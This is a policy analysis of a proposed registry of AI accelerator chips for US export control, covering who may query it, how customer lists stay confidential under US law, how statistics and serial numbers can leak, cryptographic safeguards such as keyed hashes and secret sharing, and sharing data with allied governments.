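FinCEN's conditions adapt fairly well to chips. One workable set of rules would be:

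| User | What they could look up | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| BIS licensing officers | Companies named in an application | Application number |
| BIS enforcement agents | Any company; a chip's full history | Case number, or a supervisor's approval if no case is open |
| Customs officers | Status check, with the country where the chip should be | Shipment number |
| Federal criminal investigators | Any company; a chip's full history | Case number and written reason |
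| State and local police | Status check; the full entry with a court order | Case number |
| Intelligence agencies | Questions that the custodian's staff run on the whole record | Written reason; outside review of the log |
| Congress | Totals and query statistics; named companies for a committee | Written request from the committee; closed session |
| Accredited auditors | Entries for the site they are auditing | Access ends with the audit |
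| Resellers and second-hand buyers | Hit/no-hit answer | Verified account and the seller's code |
| Lenders and insurers | Entries of their own borrowers and policyholders | Written consent |
| Researchers and the public | Totals by country | Delayed release; no total that exposes one operator |

A licensing officer deciding whether the neocloud may buy 4,000 more chips needs to see the 8,000 it already has. If she has to enter the application number, a search on a company that has not applied stands out in the log. Requiring a supervisor's approval as well would slow down an agency that is already short of staff. Enforcement agents often start from a rumour, before there is a case number, so for them a supervisor's signature is a fair substitute for the number.

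Customs officers need speed more than detail. If a crate is due on a plane in an hour, an officer only needs to learn that the servers inside should be in Thailand. The officer can then hold the crate and call BIS, which can look up the owner.

The case for requiring federal investigators to get a court order is weaker than it first appears. FinCEN's rule doesn't require one from them even for company owners' home addresses and dates of birth, and a chip entry contains much less private information. Export controls are federal law, so local police will mostly deal with accelerators as stolen goods, and a status check is enough for those cases.

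Intelligence agencies are the hardest case. Only they could match the registry against their intelligence on Chinese shell companies, but they could also use it to choose which foreign data centres to hack, and foreign customers will assume that they do. If the custodian's staff ran the searches, there would be a record of what each agency asked, and no agency would have the full registry. But some of those staff would need security clearances, and the agencies would have to tell them what they were looking for.

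Congress mainly needs to know whether the registry works, so it should get the number of entries, the share that inspectors have checked and the number of queries from each agency. A committee investigating a case like Megaspeed would need more detail, which it could get in a closed session. Auditors need serial numbers for the hall they are visiting. The custodian should choose which machines they inspect, because auditors would have to see the whole registry to draw the sample from it themselves.

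Like the banks that use FinCEN's database, a lender that takes accelerators as security should be able to look up their entries with the borrower's consent, which can be given in the loan contract. Consent should last as long as the loan, so that the registry can notify the lender if the chips move. An insurer needs much the same access, plus a way to report a theft.

Researchers can do a lot with national totals, but even these can reveal what a single operator holds. If Thailand had only two large operators, each could subtract its own chips from the total and learn the other's. The custodian should withhold the total for any country with only a few operators, though this would sometimes hide the countries researchers most want to study.

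### Ten used servers

Second-hand buyers already try to check what they are getting. In *GPU authenticity*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, the buyer of two used H100 cards asks whether they are counterfeit, because their internal identifier belongs to another version of the chip. After thieves took a truckload of graphics cards in October 2021, the manufacturer EVGA (2021) told buyers they could check serial numbers on its warranty page. In *Stolen EVGA RTX 30-series GPUs go around the world*, Carnevale describes a buyer who used the page to learn that cards on sale in Vietnam came from the truck. But this buyer had already paid, and Carnevale doubted that people would return cards that were so hard to find.

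Suppose that in early 2028 the smaller rental company offers a Thai university 80 chips, in ten of its 125 servers. The neocloud sold the servers without a licence, so the registry still lists them in the neocloud's hall. If the university could only check the numbers against a list of stolen or missing chips, it would get "no match" for all ten servers, because nobody has reported them missing, and would take that as a good sign.

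A better query would include the seller's name. The university enters the ten serial numbers and the rental company's name, and the registry shows whether that company is the recorded holder. A "no match" result is a warning, and the university can ask for the licence before it pays. It learns nothing about the neocloud, including its name, address and other 875 servers. If the sale had been lawful and on record, the university would have got ten matches and learned nothing about anyone else.

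The custodian has to explain what "no match" means. In *How to check GPU serial number*, a forum thread, a buyer considering a used Nvidia card enters its serial number on a checking page and gets "not found". That could mean the card is fake, the number was mistyped or the page does not cover that card. The registry should have a separate answer for chips sold before it began. A dishonest seller could also copy serial numbers from servers it lawfully holds, so the university should verify the chips' identities cryptographically before it pays.

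### Guessing serial numbers

Apple once ran a public page where buyers of used devices could check for Activation Lock, which makes a stolen device unusable. Hackers changed a character or two of an invalid serial number and checked the results on the page until they found a valid one, which they needed to unlock stolen devices. Apple removed the page without giving a reason, but MacRumors' *Apple's Activation Lock Website Played Key Role in Hack* (2017) suggests the hack was why.

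A chip registry that accepts a seller's name would be a more tempting target. If a rival of the neocloud owned one server from the same batch and the serial numbers ran in order, it could look up the next 10,000 numbers, naming the neocloud as the seller each time, and count the matches. Repeating this for 20 competitors would take 200,000 queries, which a script could send in an afternoon.

A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch that to 2,000 days without affecting the university. But 50 fake accounts would cut it to 40 days, so the custodian would have to check who opens an account. That takes staff time, and some small buyers will skip the lookup if signing up is a nuisance. Large resellers would need higher limits, and they compete with the companies they could look up.

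Requiring a code from the seller is a stronger defence. The rental company would ask the registry for a one-time code covering the ten servers and pass it to the university. The rival could not get a code for servers that nobody had offered it. Smugglers would refuse to provide one, and honest buyers could treat the refusal as a warning. However, every lawful seller would need an account, including companies that sell old servers once every few years.

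Thieves and smugglers could also use the missing list to sell unlisted chips openly and send the flagged ones to buyers who don't check. The code would stop most thieves, because they are not the recorded holders. It would not stop the neocloud from checking its own servers to learn whether BIS suspects it. Investigators could use a silent flag, which leaves the answer unchanged but alerts BIS when anyone looks up the chip. The university might then buy servers that the government already knew were suspect, so silent flags should expire after perhaps 30 days unless a supervisor renews them. Decoy serial numbers, which belong to no real chip, are a simpler trap. An honest buyer might enter one through a typing error, but a script working through the range would hit dozens.

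Officials who can search by company can do more damage than any of these outsiders, and the main defence is to log their searches and have someone review the log. The log also needs protection, because it would show that the university was about to buy ten servers, and from whom. The custodian could keep officials' queries permanently, as FinCEN's rule requires, and delete buyers' queries after a year.

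### Who answers the query

Nvidia could start offering status checks soon, since its *Enterprise Support Services* page already lets all users check a product's warranty. But the checks would show Nvidia who was buying used servers, which compete with its new ones. Its support records are also a poor guide to second-hand chips because support does not pass to the next owner, according to its support documentation. Nvidia would need to keep its sales staff out of the registry, and an outsider would have to read the lookup log. Nvidia is also badly placed to judge whether an intelligence agency has a good enough reason to look up an entry, particularly when that agency's government decides Nvidia's export licences.

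If Commerce held the registry, it could give its own officers and customs direct access, but it would have trouble refusing other parts of the government. The log of lookups should therefore go to someone outside the department, such as GAO, which already audits access to FinCEN's database every year. Resellers abroad may also hesitate to enter their deals on a US government website, so Commerce could have a contractor run the hit/no-hit service and pass on only the queries that involve a flagged chip.

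An independent custodian would be freer to reject a vague request from BIS. But if its staff had to approve every query, a crate would be gone before the customs officer checking it got an answer. The custodian could instead answer status checks automatically and have its staff review only company searches and questions about the whole record.

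## How can customer lists be kept confidential?

Access rules bind only people who get the customer list through the custodian. The list can also get out through a break-in, a lawsuit, a public-records request or statistics published in good faith.

### What competitors, thieves and spies would look for

A registry entry shows who bought the chips, how many, when, and where they are. The buyer's name is often the least secret of these, because neoclouds advertise the hardware they rent out, but sellers have more reason to protect it. A Thai reseller earns its margin by knowing who is buying in Thailand, and a rival with its customer list could call every buyer.

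A competitor that knew the neocloud had bought about $400 million of chips could guess its loan payments and undercut its prices while the new hall was still half empty. An investor who learned early that a large cloud company had halved its next order could trade on that information. The address would be useful to thieves and foreign militaries.

Some of these facts also stay sensitive longer than others. By 2030 hardly anyone will care how many chips the neocloud bought in March 2027, but the address will be sensitive for as long as the servers are there. The custodian could therefore set separate secrecy periods rather than one for the whole entry, releasing old quantities after a few years and never releasing an address.

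Adding entries together creates new secrets, such as a country's total computing power or a designer's production.

### What Nvidia already discloses

US accounting rules make a listed company report any customer that brings in 10% or more of its revenue, but let it withhold the customer's name. Fortune (2025) reported that "Customer A" and "Customer B" together made up 39% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia reported one such customer, at 16% of its $96.2 billion revenue. Three customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% in the following quarter, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia*.

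These are direct customers, including server builders, distributors and cloud companies, and the chips may end up with someone else. Nvidia also assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, and warns that the shipping location may differ. The 8,000-chip order would count as American revenue because the server builder is American. Revenue from all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China was only $1.3 billion in the July quarter, so investors would learn almost nothing from the filing about chip sales to Thailand.

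The same filing shows that removing a name is weak protection. Nvidia has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data centre campus in Ohio, and attached a form of the contract. The contract blacks out the tenant's name but leaves in the town, the power capacity of 4.25 gigawatts and the $105 billion cap. A note elsewhere in the filing gives the same figures and identifies the tenant as an affiliate of OpenAI. Nvidia evidently didn't mind people knowing, but a registry that deleted names and kept unusual quantities would expose its largest buyers in the same way.

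### Section 1761(h)

If Commerce held the registry, the main legal protection for customer lists would be section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act. The clause, in the US Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, covers licence applications and anything Commerce obtains through a reporting requirement, an enforcement activity or an international agreement. Commerce must withhold this information from the public unless the Secretary determines that releasing it is in the national interest. The House Rules Committee's June 2026 amendment would apply the same clause to the chip record. The negotiators may have changed that paragraph, so the final defence act will need checking when it is published.

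The clause tightly limits disclosure to the public but allows wide sharing within the government. Officials must pass relevant information to other agencies that enforce export controls, and may share it case by case with agencies that don't. The chairman or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can obtain any of the information on request. The committee must keep confidential material secret unless the full committee decides that secrecy is against the national interest. The Government Accountability Office can also see the information, but may pass it on only to Congress. Unlike FinCEN's access rule, the clause doesn't require a log of who looked at what.

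The clause doesn't define "national interest," and the Secretary doesn't have to warn the company before publishing its data. A company would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions. But the next section of the export control law exempts Commerce's work from that act's provisions on court review, and the June amendment would extend the exemption to the chip record. The neocloud might therefore have no ordinary way to stop the Secretary from publishing its entry.

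eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* similarly makes export filings confidential and limits their use to official purposes, though these include export control by the State Department, customs and immigration enforcement.

### Requests from the public

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a foreign competitor, request a federal agency's records, but the agency may refuse if an exemption applies. Exemption 3 covers records protected by another statute, such as section 1761(h). ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)* lists that section's predecessor among the laws that agencies have cited when refusing requests.

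Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers confidential business information, would be the fallback. The Supreme Court made it much easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each shop received in food stamps. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. It left open whether the promise is necessary.

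Records of chip sales would easily pass this test, because sellers keep them private and section 1761(h) amounts to a promise of confidentiality. Site addresses might not always pass, since some operators announce the locations of their data centres in press releases. A custodian should therefore ask companies which fields they treat as secret when they register, so that this is not disputed after a request for the records arrives.

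The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal confidential business information without legal authority, with a penalty of up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. It doesn't protect a company whose data the Secretary has lawfully decided to publish.

### Protection outside the government

Most of these laws apply only when the government has the data. A chipmaker or private custodian doesn't have to answer public-records requests, but its staff aren't covered by the criminal penalty for officials.

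| Holder | Can the public request the data? | Main deterrent against leaks | Who can still obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | No | Lawsuits over contracts or trade secrets | BIS, courts, Congress |
| Commerce | Yes, but section 1761(h) normally requires a refusal | Trade Secrets Act | Congress, GAO, other agencies |
| Contractor keeping records for Commerce | Yes, on the same terms as Commerce | Its contract, and possible prosecution under other laws | The same as for Commerce |
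| Licensed private firm | Only copies that an agency holds | Lawsuits and loss of its licence | BIS, courts, Congress |
| Treaty body | Only copies that a US agency holds | The body's own staff rules | Member governments, as the treaty allows |

The Commerce Department could obtain the registry even if it were privately held. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Secretary of Commerce inspect and obtain the records of anyone subject to the law, and demand them by subpoena. A private custodian might also have to produce entries in a lawsuit between two of its users.

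A treaty body would need a special arrangement to keep customer lists confidential, and chemical weapons inspections are a precedent. Business information that American companies report under the Chemical Weapons Convention is exempt from public-records requests under *22 USC 6744*. But the law makes an exception for the convention's Technical Secretariat, the staff of the inspecting body, and a regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile provides for disclosure to it. Once the Secretariat has the information, the company depends on the treaty's secrecy rules. Under the convention, the inspecting body is not liable for leaks by its staff, which a chip company would probably find hard to accept.

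### The 2021 request for customer data

The US Commerce Department has tried to collect chip companies' customer data before. In September 2021, during the global chip shortage, it sent the industry a questionnaire about stock, orders and delivery times. It also asked for each product's top customers, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Answers were voluntary and due on 8 November, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that can compel companies to cooperate, if they withheld information.

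The request caused controversy in Taiwan and South Korea, where some people feared that Washington was demanding trade secrets. The Japan Times (2021) reported that South Korea's finance ministry described its companies' replies as a "voluntary submission" and said they were negotiating over how much to include.

By the deadline, Raimondo had called the heads of all the major chip producers and received a promise from each, according to Bloomberg. But the largest foreign producers did not identify their customers. TSMC said it had disclosed no confidential customer information, Taipei Times (2021) reported. Samsung cited "contractual obligations" as its reason for not naming customers, and said it had consulted Commerce first. SK Hynix, another South Korean chipmaker, said it had provided data in a way that kept its clients' trust.

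The US Department of Commerce published only aggregates from the more than 150 responses to its request for information on the semiconductor supply chain. *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reported, for example, that buyers' median stock of scarce chips had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five days in 2021. A median across many buyers reveals almost nothing about any one of them. The department called the quantity and quality of the responses high, though it was still pursuing companies that had provided little or no information.

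The exercise still worked without the customers' names because Commerce wanted to find out which kinds of chip were scarce, but a registry would fail without them. If the designer in the Bangkok example supplied production figures and left out its customers, Commerce would know only that 8,000 chips existed.

The June amendment would create a legal duty to disclose, which would remove the excuse that Samsung used, at least under contracts with the usual exceptions. The guaranty attached to Nvidia's July filing has a typical confidentiality clause, which exempts information that a party must disclose by law and requires two business days' notice where practicable. Commerce would still have to persuade foreign companies that it could keep their answers safe, or they would look for reasons to give as little information as possible.

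### Break-ins at Commerce

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a mixed record of keeping data confidential. In 2006, hackers working through Chinese servers broke into its computers. The bureau replaced hundreds of workstations, and officials said they had no evidence that the hackers had taken data.

In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China read Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email while her department was tightening the chip controls. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which they used to forge login tokens for the company's cloud email service and open the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. The department could have lost the emails even with perfect security in its own offices, because the weakness was at a supplier.

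A chipmaker would not necessarily keep the registry safer. Nvidia confirmed in 2022 that hackers had taken employees' passwords and company information from its network. Breaches like this are a reason to design the registry so that one stolen password or key doesn't open all of it.

### How a harmless total gives a buyer away

A custodian can also leak data by publishing statistics. Suppose three companies in a country hold 6,000, 1,500 and 500 chips, and the registry publishes only the total of 8,000. The company with 1,500 can subtract its own chips and learn that the other two hold 6,500 between them. If it guesses that the largest company holds all 6,500, it overestimates by only 500 chips, or 8%.

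Statistical agencies use the p-percent rule to catch this. They withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p percent. In symbols, with total T and the two largest contributions x₁ and x₂, they withhold the total when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

Here the left side is 500. If p is 10, the right side is 600, so the custodian should withhold the total. If p is 5, the right side is 300, so the custodian may publish it. Agencies generally keep their value of p secret because knowing it would help an outsider narrow the estimate.

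This rule is better than requiring a minimum number of companies. Three companies with 3,000, 2,500 and 2,500 chips would pass comfortably, because neither of the smaller two could estimate the largest company's count to within less than 2,500. A country with one very large operator and 20 tiny ones could fail. But the rule assumes that companies don't pool what they know. In the original example, the two smaller companies could work out the leader's 6,000 exactly by sharing their own counts.

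Withholding one number is often not enough. If the registry publishes a total for Southeast Asia and for every country in it except Thailand, anyone can recover the Thai figure by subtraction, so the custodian would have to withhold a second country's figure. Regular publication can also reveal orders. If Thailand's total rose from 12,000 chips in one quarter to 20,000 in the next, and the neocloud announced a new hall that spring, readers could infer that it had ordered 8,000.

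Nvidia's July filing shows how restated totals can reveal one customer's spending. Nvidia moved an unnamed company from its group for smaller AI clouds and other businesses into its "Hyperscale" group, and restated earlier revenue to match. The new figures imply Hyperscale revenue of $43.1 billion for the first quarter. Subtracting the figure Nvidia originally gave for that quarter gives the company's spending over those three months, provided Nvidia changed nothing else. Analysts can probably identify the company, because few businesses fit the description.

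Rounding helps hide small differences between published totals. If the registry rounded every total to the nearest 5,000 chips and published once a year, a single order, such as one for a data hall in Bangkok, would be much harder to pick out, and researchers would still see which countries' totals were growing quickly.

### Counting chips from their serial numbers

Serial numbers can reveal production even if the custodian publishes nothing. Suppose a designer numbers a batch of chips from 1 upwards, and a competitor sees 20 of them at random, perhaps in second-hand listings. The highest number it sees is 7,600. The batch is probably a little larger than that, because the competitor is unlikely to have seen the very last chip. The standard estimate adds the average gap between the numbers in the sample:

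N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

where m is the highest number and k is the sample size. With m = 7,600 and k = 20, N is 7,979. For a sample this small the typical error is about 380, or 5%.

Allied economists used this method on captured German tanks in the Second World War. For August 1942 they estimated that Germany was making 327 tanks a month, while conventional intelligence had put the figure at about 1,550. German records later showed 342.

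Assigning serial numbers at random from a very large range would solve this problem. If ten million chips share a range of 10¹³ numbers, a sample reveals nothing about the size of the batch, and only one guess in a million matches a real chip. Random numbering would also make it harder for a competitor to find chips by trying thousands of consecutive numbers in a public lookup. But designers have already numbered existing chips, and a registry can't relabel servers that are already abroad.

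### Seventeen minutes to undo a hash

To protect the data if its database is stolen, the custodian could store only hashes of the serial numbers. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody can run the function backwards. When a customs officer typed in a serial number, the system would hash it and look for a match.

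The thief can recover the serial numbers without reversing the function, by hashing every possible number and checking for matches with the stolen hashes. If a serial number has 13 digits, there are 10¹³ possibilities, and one good gaming graphics card, which can compute 10¹⁰ hashes a second, will try them all in about 17 minutes. Company names are even easier to recover, since only a few thousand companies could plausibly be on the list.

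Deliberately slow hash functions help protect serial numbers. If each guess took a hundredth of a second, one processor would need more than 3,000 years to make 10¹³ guesses, although a well-funded government could use many thousands of processors. Slow hashing doesn't protect company names, because trying 10,000 of them at that speed takes only 100 seconds.

A keyed hash is much stronger than an unkeyed one. It mixes a long secret key into the calculation, so a thief who has the database but not the key cannot test any guess. An insider who has both can unscramble everything in the same 17 minutes it would take with an unkeyed hash, so a separate organisation should hold the key.

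### Looking up a chip without naming it

Blinding lets that separate organisation (the key office) do its job without learning any serial numbers. When the university wants to check a used server, its software converts the serial number and the seller's name into a large number, x, and raises x to a random secret power, r. The key office receives xʳ, which looks random, raises it to its own secret power, k, and sends back the result. The university's software undoes r, leaving xᵏ, a token that nobody could have produced without the key office's help. The calculation uses a number system in which working out the power from the result is infeasible.

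The custodian holds a list of such tokens, one for each chip and its recorded holder. The university downloads a small slice of the list, such as all the tokens that begin with the same three characters as its own, and checks for a match on a university computer. A match means the seller is the recorded holder. The key office never sees the serial number, and the custodian never learns which chip the university is buying. In 2019 Google launched a tool that used much the same method to tell people whether their passwords had appeared in a breach.

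The key office can still limit lookups, because each one needs its help. Even if it allowed a million a second, trying all 10¹³ serial numbers with one seller's name would take 116 days, and somebody would notice.

Tokens could also expose some diversion. Suppose all companies use the same method to file a token for each chip, based only on its serial number. In October the smaller rental company files 1,000 tokens that already appear under the neocloud's account. The custodian can see that two companies claim the same chips, without knowing any serial numbers, and can ask BIS to investigate. This only works if the buyer files honestly, and two colluding companies could agree that one of them won't file.

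Hiding queries from the custodian weakens enforcement, because silent flags and decoy serial numbers only work if the custodian can see what people look up. Commerce would therefore probably prefer ordinary lookups, while an independent custodian trying to attract nervous foreign buyers might choose blinded ones.

### Records that never leave the company

A registry could also let each company keep its own records but make them difficult to change secretly. The neocloud would publish a commitment, a short code that it calculates from its full list of chips. The code reveals nothing about the list, but any later change would produce a different code.

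To calculate the code, the neocloud adds a long random number to each of the 8,000 entries and hashes each one. It then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains, which it publishes in March. In December an inspector picks entry 4,711 at random. The neocloud shows her the entry with its random number and 13 intermediate hashes, and her laptop recalculates the published code in a moment. This confirms that the entry was on the March list without showing her the other 7,999. Without the random numbers, anyone who saw the intermediate hashes could guess serial numbers in 17 minutes.

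The technology is mature, since web browsers already use the same structure to check public logs of the certificates that identify websites. For chips, it would keep companies from rewriting their books after an inspection begins. It would also make a chain of trace requests like the one for guns more reliable, because each seller's answer would have to match a commitment made at the time of the sale.

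But a company can refuse to open an entry or go bankrupt and lose its files. The neocloud could also give an investigator a correct list for March but none for October. BIS would need the power to penalise companies for missing answers, and somebody would have to keep an encrypted backup.

### Three keys out of five

Some facts, such as the addresses of data halls, only need to be read occasionally. The custodian can encrypt them so that several organisations must cooperate to read any of them. This uses secret sharing, which dates from 1979. If the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and five people each hold one point on the line, any two of them can find the secret because two points fix a line. One person alone knows nothing about it. With a curve that takes three points to fix, three of the five must cooperate.

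In modern versions, each keyholder uses its share to do part of the decryption, and nobody ever assembles the whole key. For a Commerce registry, the five keyholders might be BIS, the department's inspector general, GAO, an accredited audit firm and a retired judge. A hacker who repeated the 2023 theft and got one organisation's share would have to break into two more to read any addresses.

Requiring any three of five keyholders is more practical than requiring all three of three. If each keyholder answers within the hour 95% of the time, all three of three will answer in time 86% of the time, while at least three of five will do so 99.9% of the time. These figures hold only if keyholders miss the deadline independently of one another, which would not be true during a government shutdown. Getting an address would still take longer than checking a status, so an answer that a customs officer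 needs within an hour should not depend on this process.

Statistics can be compiled in a similar way. The operator with 6,000 chips could split its number into three random-looking parts, such as 9,112, −4,305 and 1,193, and send each part to a different server. Other operators would do the same. Each server would add up the parts it received, and the three sums together would give the national total without any server seeing a company's figure. Danish sugar-beet farmers used this kind of calculation in 2008 to set a market price without revealing their bids. This method doesn't remove the need for the p-percent rule, because the 1,500-chip operator can still subtract its own chips from the total.

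### False entries and willing keyholders

None of these methods can verify that an entry was true when the company filed it. If the neocloud sells 1,000 chips but still lists 8,000, it can commit to the false list and encrypt it. Some false entries would conflict with a seller's or buyer's records, and attestation can show that a Blackwell chip is genuine and switched on. Checking the remaining entries requires someone to visit the data hall and count the chips.

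The methods also hide less from BIS than they first appear to, because BIS will have the neocloud's name and the number of chips from the licence application. Splitting the record would mainly protect the chips' exact addresses, their later history and sales that needed no licence, and it would protect these more from thieves and other agencies than from BIS.

Keyholders can also agree to open the records. If three of the five work for the same government, one order from the president might be enough to reveal every address. Choosing keyholders who answer to different people matters more than the mathematics, and would be the hardest part for a purely American registry.

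Investigators would lose flexibility if the record were split. Analysts can easily search an ordinary database for inconsistencies between companies' reports, and can test a new idea the next day. With a split record, engineers have to build each kind of query in advance, and the keyholders have to approve it.

Ansari lists privacy-preserving verification among the tools that international proposals depend on but that are not yet good enough for governance. Much of that work is about proving what a chip has computed without revealing the customer's data, which is harder than keeping a customer list confidential. Keyed lookups, commitments and shared keys are already in everyday use elsewhere, but nobody has built a version that hundreds of resellers and data centres in different countries could use without mistakes. A small Thai rental company will be more likely to lose its random numbers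 than to have them stolen.

In a simpler and sensible first version, Commerce or another custodian could hold names and quantities in an ordinary, well-guarded database, store serial numbers as keyed hashes with the key kept elsewhere, and encrypt exact addresses so that decrypting them takes any three of five keys. A thief who copied the database would learn, for example, that a Thai neocloud has 8,000 chips, much of which its competitors could guess, but not the chips' serial numbers or exact address.

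## How much should be shared with allied governments?

The neocloud's data hall is in Thailand, where American officials can enter only if the Thai government lets them. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a government blocked an inspection for 60 days, the foreign buyer would go on BIS's Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, the buyer could go on the Entity List, which usually ends the trade. China had held up checks for years but allowed them again within weeks of the announcement. Russia kept refusing, and BIS moved a group of Russian companies to the Entity List.

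A record of American exports also shows only the first country the goods reach. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a blacklisted Chinese company without a licence. An American list would have shown those machines in South Korea, while Korean customs would have had the record of their leaving.

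Evidence about the 8,000-chip order is split in the same way. The serial numbers and the licence are in American files. The Thai government can see tax invoices, company accounts, power bills and customs declarations, and it can send someone to visit in person. A Thai customs officer who opened a crate with some of the missing servers would have the power to stop them but no way to know that they should stay in Thailand.

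### The November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips need a licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes the choice of those five to a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. It also lets the Commerce Secretary add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the four Asian countries had become top-ten importers of AI chips, importing far more than the size of their economies would suggest.

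Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need a licence in the five countries, as long as the seller reports the shipments. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), those reports are monthly. Whoever makes the transfer must file them. If the small rental company in the Bangkok example were the Thai arm of an American cloud provider, the neocloud could sell it the 125 servers without a licence but would have to report the sale to BIS.

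A second part of the rule covers renting and applies worldwide. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, 2026). If the neocloud's 8,000 chips were H100s, it could rent about 9% of them to Chinese companies before reaching the limit. The rule exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop.

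If a foreign data centre won't tell an exporter how it checks who owns or controls its customers, A&O Shearman treats the refusal as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before selling. Holland & Knight reads the rule more strictly and expects BIS to presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

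The 12-million limit also covers separate sites that operate as one pool, even in different countries. For example, a company could rent a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Thailand and 400 in Malaysia, with a network linking the two halls. The 900 chips together would exceed the limit, but each government, looking only at its own territory, would see a company below it.

### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia has begun to build its own records. Since July 2025 it has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

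Power use is worth asking for because it is hard to hide. A Blackwell server with eight chips draws about 14 kilowatts at full load, so the neocloud's 1,000 servers would draw about 14 megawatts, and selling 125 of them would cut that by nearly 2. But the load also falls when a hall has fewer customers, so a drop would only be a reason to visit. Malaysia's figures would also be national. They would show chips arriving and perhaps leaving, but not whether the chips had a licence to be there.

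In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. The servers came from Dell and Super Micro, cost about $390 million, and went from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister said the police had acted on an anonymous tip. He said the servers might contain Nvidia chips, and that Singapore had asked the United States whether they included export-controlled items.

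Singaporean police had the suspects and the paperwork but still had to ask another government what was in the boxes. The suspects were charged with fraud because Singapore doesn't regard itself as legally bound to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. It enforces multilateral controls, and expects companies in Singapore not to use the country to evade unilateral ones. With access to a registry, its police could learn that a supplier had been deceived about the end-user, which is a crime under Singapore's own law, but the American licence requirement still wouldn't become Singaporean law.

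### What BIS can pass on today

American law restricts sharing with allies less than one might expect. Section 1761(h) restricts publication, and passing an entry in confidence to a foreign customs service isn't publication. But the clause sets terms only for sharing with US agencies and Congress, not with allies, so BIS would be wise to base any regular exchange on a written agreement. The clause also protects data that an ally sends under such an agreement, so a competitor could not obtain it through an American public-records request.

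Governments already have several channels for sharing export enforcement information. Customs mutual assistance agreements let customs services ask each other for documents and evidence, and the United States has dozens of them, including one signed with Singapore in 2014. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand formed a group to coordinate export enforcement. BIS also posts export control officers abroad. Governments use these channels to share information about cases that are already open.

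The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tell one another when they refuse a licence to export a listed item to a non-member. For the more sensitive items, they do so within 60 days, naming the buyer and giving the reason. Other members can still approve the sale, but they have to report it if they do so within three years of the refusal. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also makes exporters report some sales of sensitive goods, unless the goods are going to another member.

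Sharing registry data through the Wassenaar Arrangement would do little for accelerators. None of the five countries in the November rule is a member. The main American controls on AI chips are national measures that Wassenaar hasn't adopted, and it is unlikely to adopt them soon because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

The European Union's system is stricter. Before a member state licenses a sensitive export, it must check a shared electronic system for other members' refusals of essentially identical exports, so a company refused in one country can't apply in another without officials there learning of the refusal. If the state finds a refusal, it must consult the member that issued it, and explain its decision to the other members if it goes ahead.

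However, both systems share only refusals, and BIS would have approved the 8,000-chip order, so neither would include anything about the neocloud until someone refused one of its orders.

### Laws that keep data at home

The House amendment of June 2026 has no clause on sharing the chip record with allies, but it does address foreign laws that may stop the data reaching Washington. When Commerce proposes its rules, it must explain how they would work in countries with privacy laws or laws requiring companies to store certain data inside the country, "providing flexibility if such laws require novel or flexible approaches" (House Rules Committee). Commerce may also set different security requirements for different regions and companies.

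Data localisation laws will probably be a bigger problem than privacy laws, because privacy laws mostly protect people and registry entries mostly name companies. The US Commerce Department could use its flexibility to let a Thai operator keep its list in Thailand and show it to a local auditor, or to accept the Thai government's count instead of an American one.

China may be the hardest case. Since January 2026 BIS has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, and the amendment would let Commerce record the location and end-user of those chips. But China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. Commerce can refuse the next licence if a buyer doesn't report, but even a flexible American rule couldn't make reporting legal in China without that approval.

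### Why allies hesitate

Allied governments have good reason to worry about how far American rules reach. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay BIS $36 million for selling sensors and car software to Huawei, shipped from outside the United States. American law covered these sales through the rule on foreign goods made with American technology. Under the November rule, two Thai companies need Washington's permission for a sale in Bangkok.

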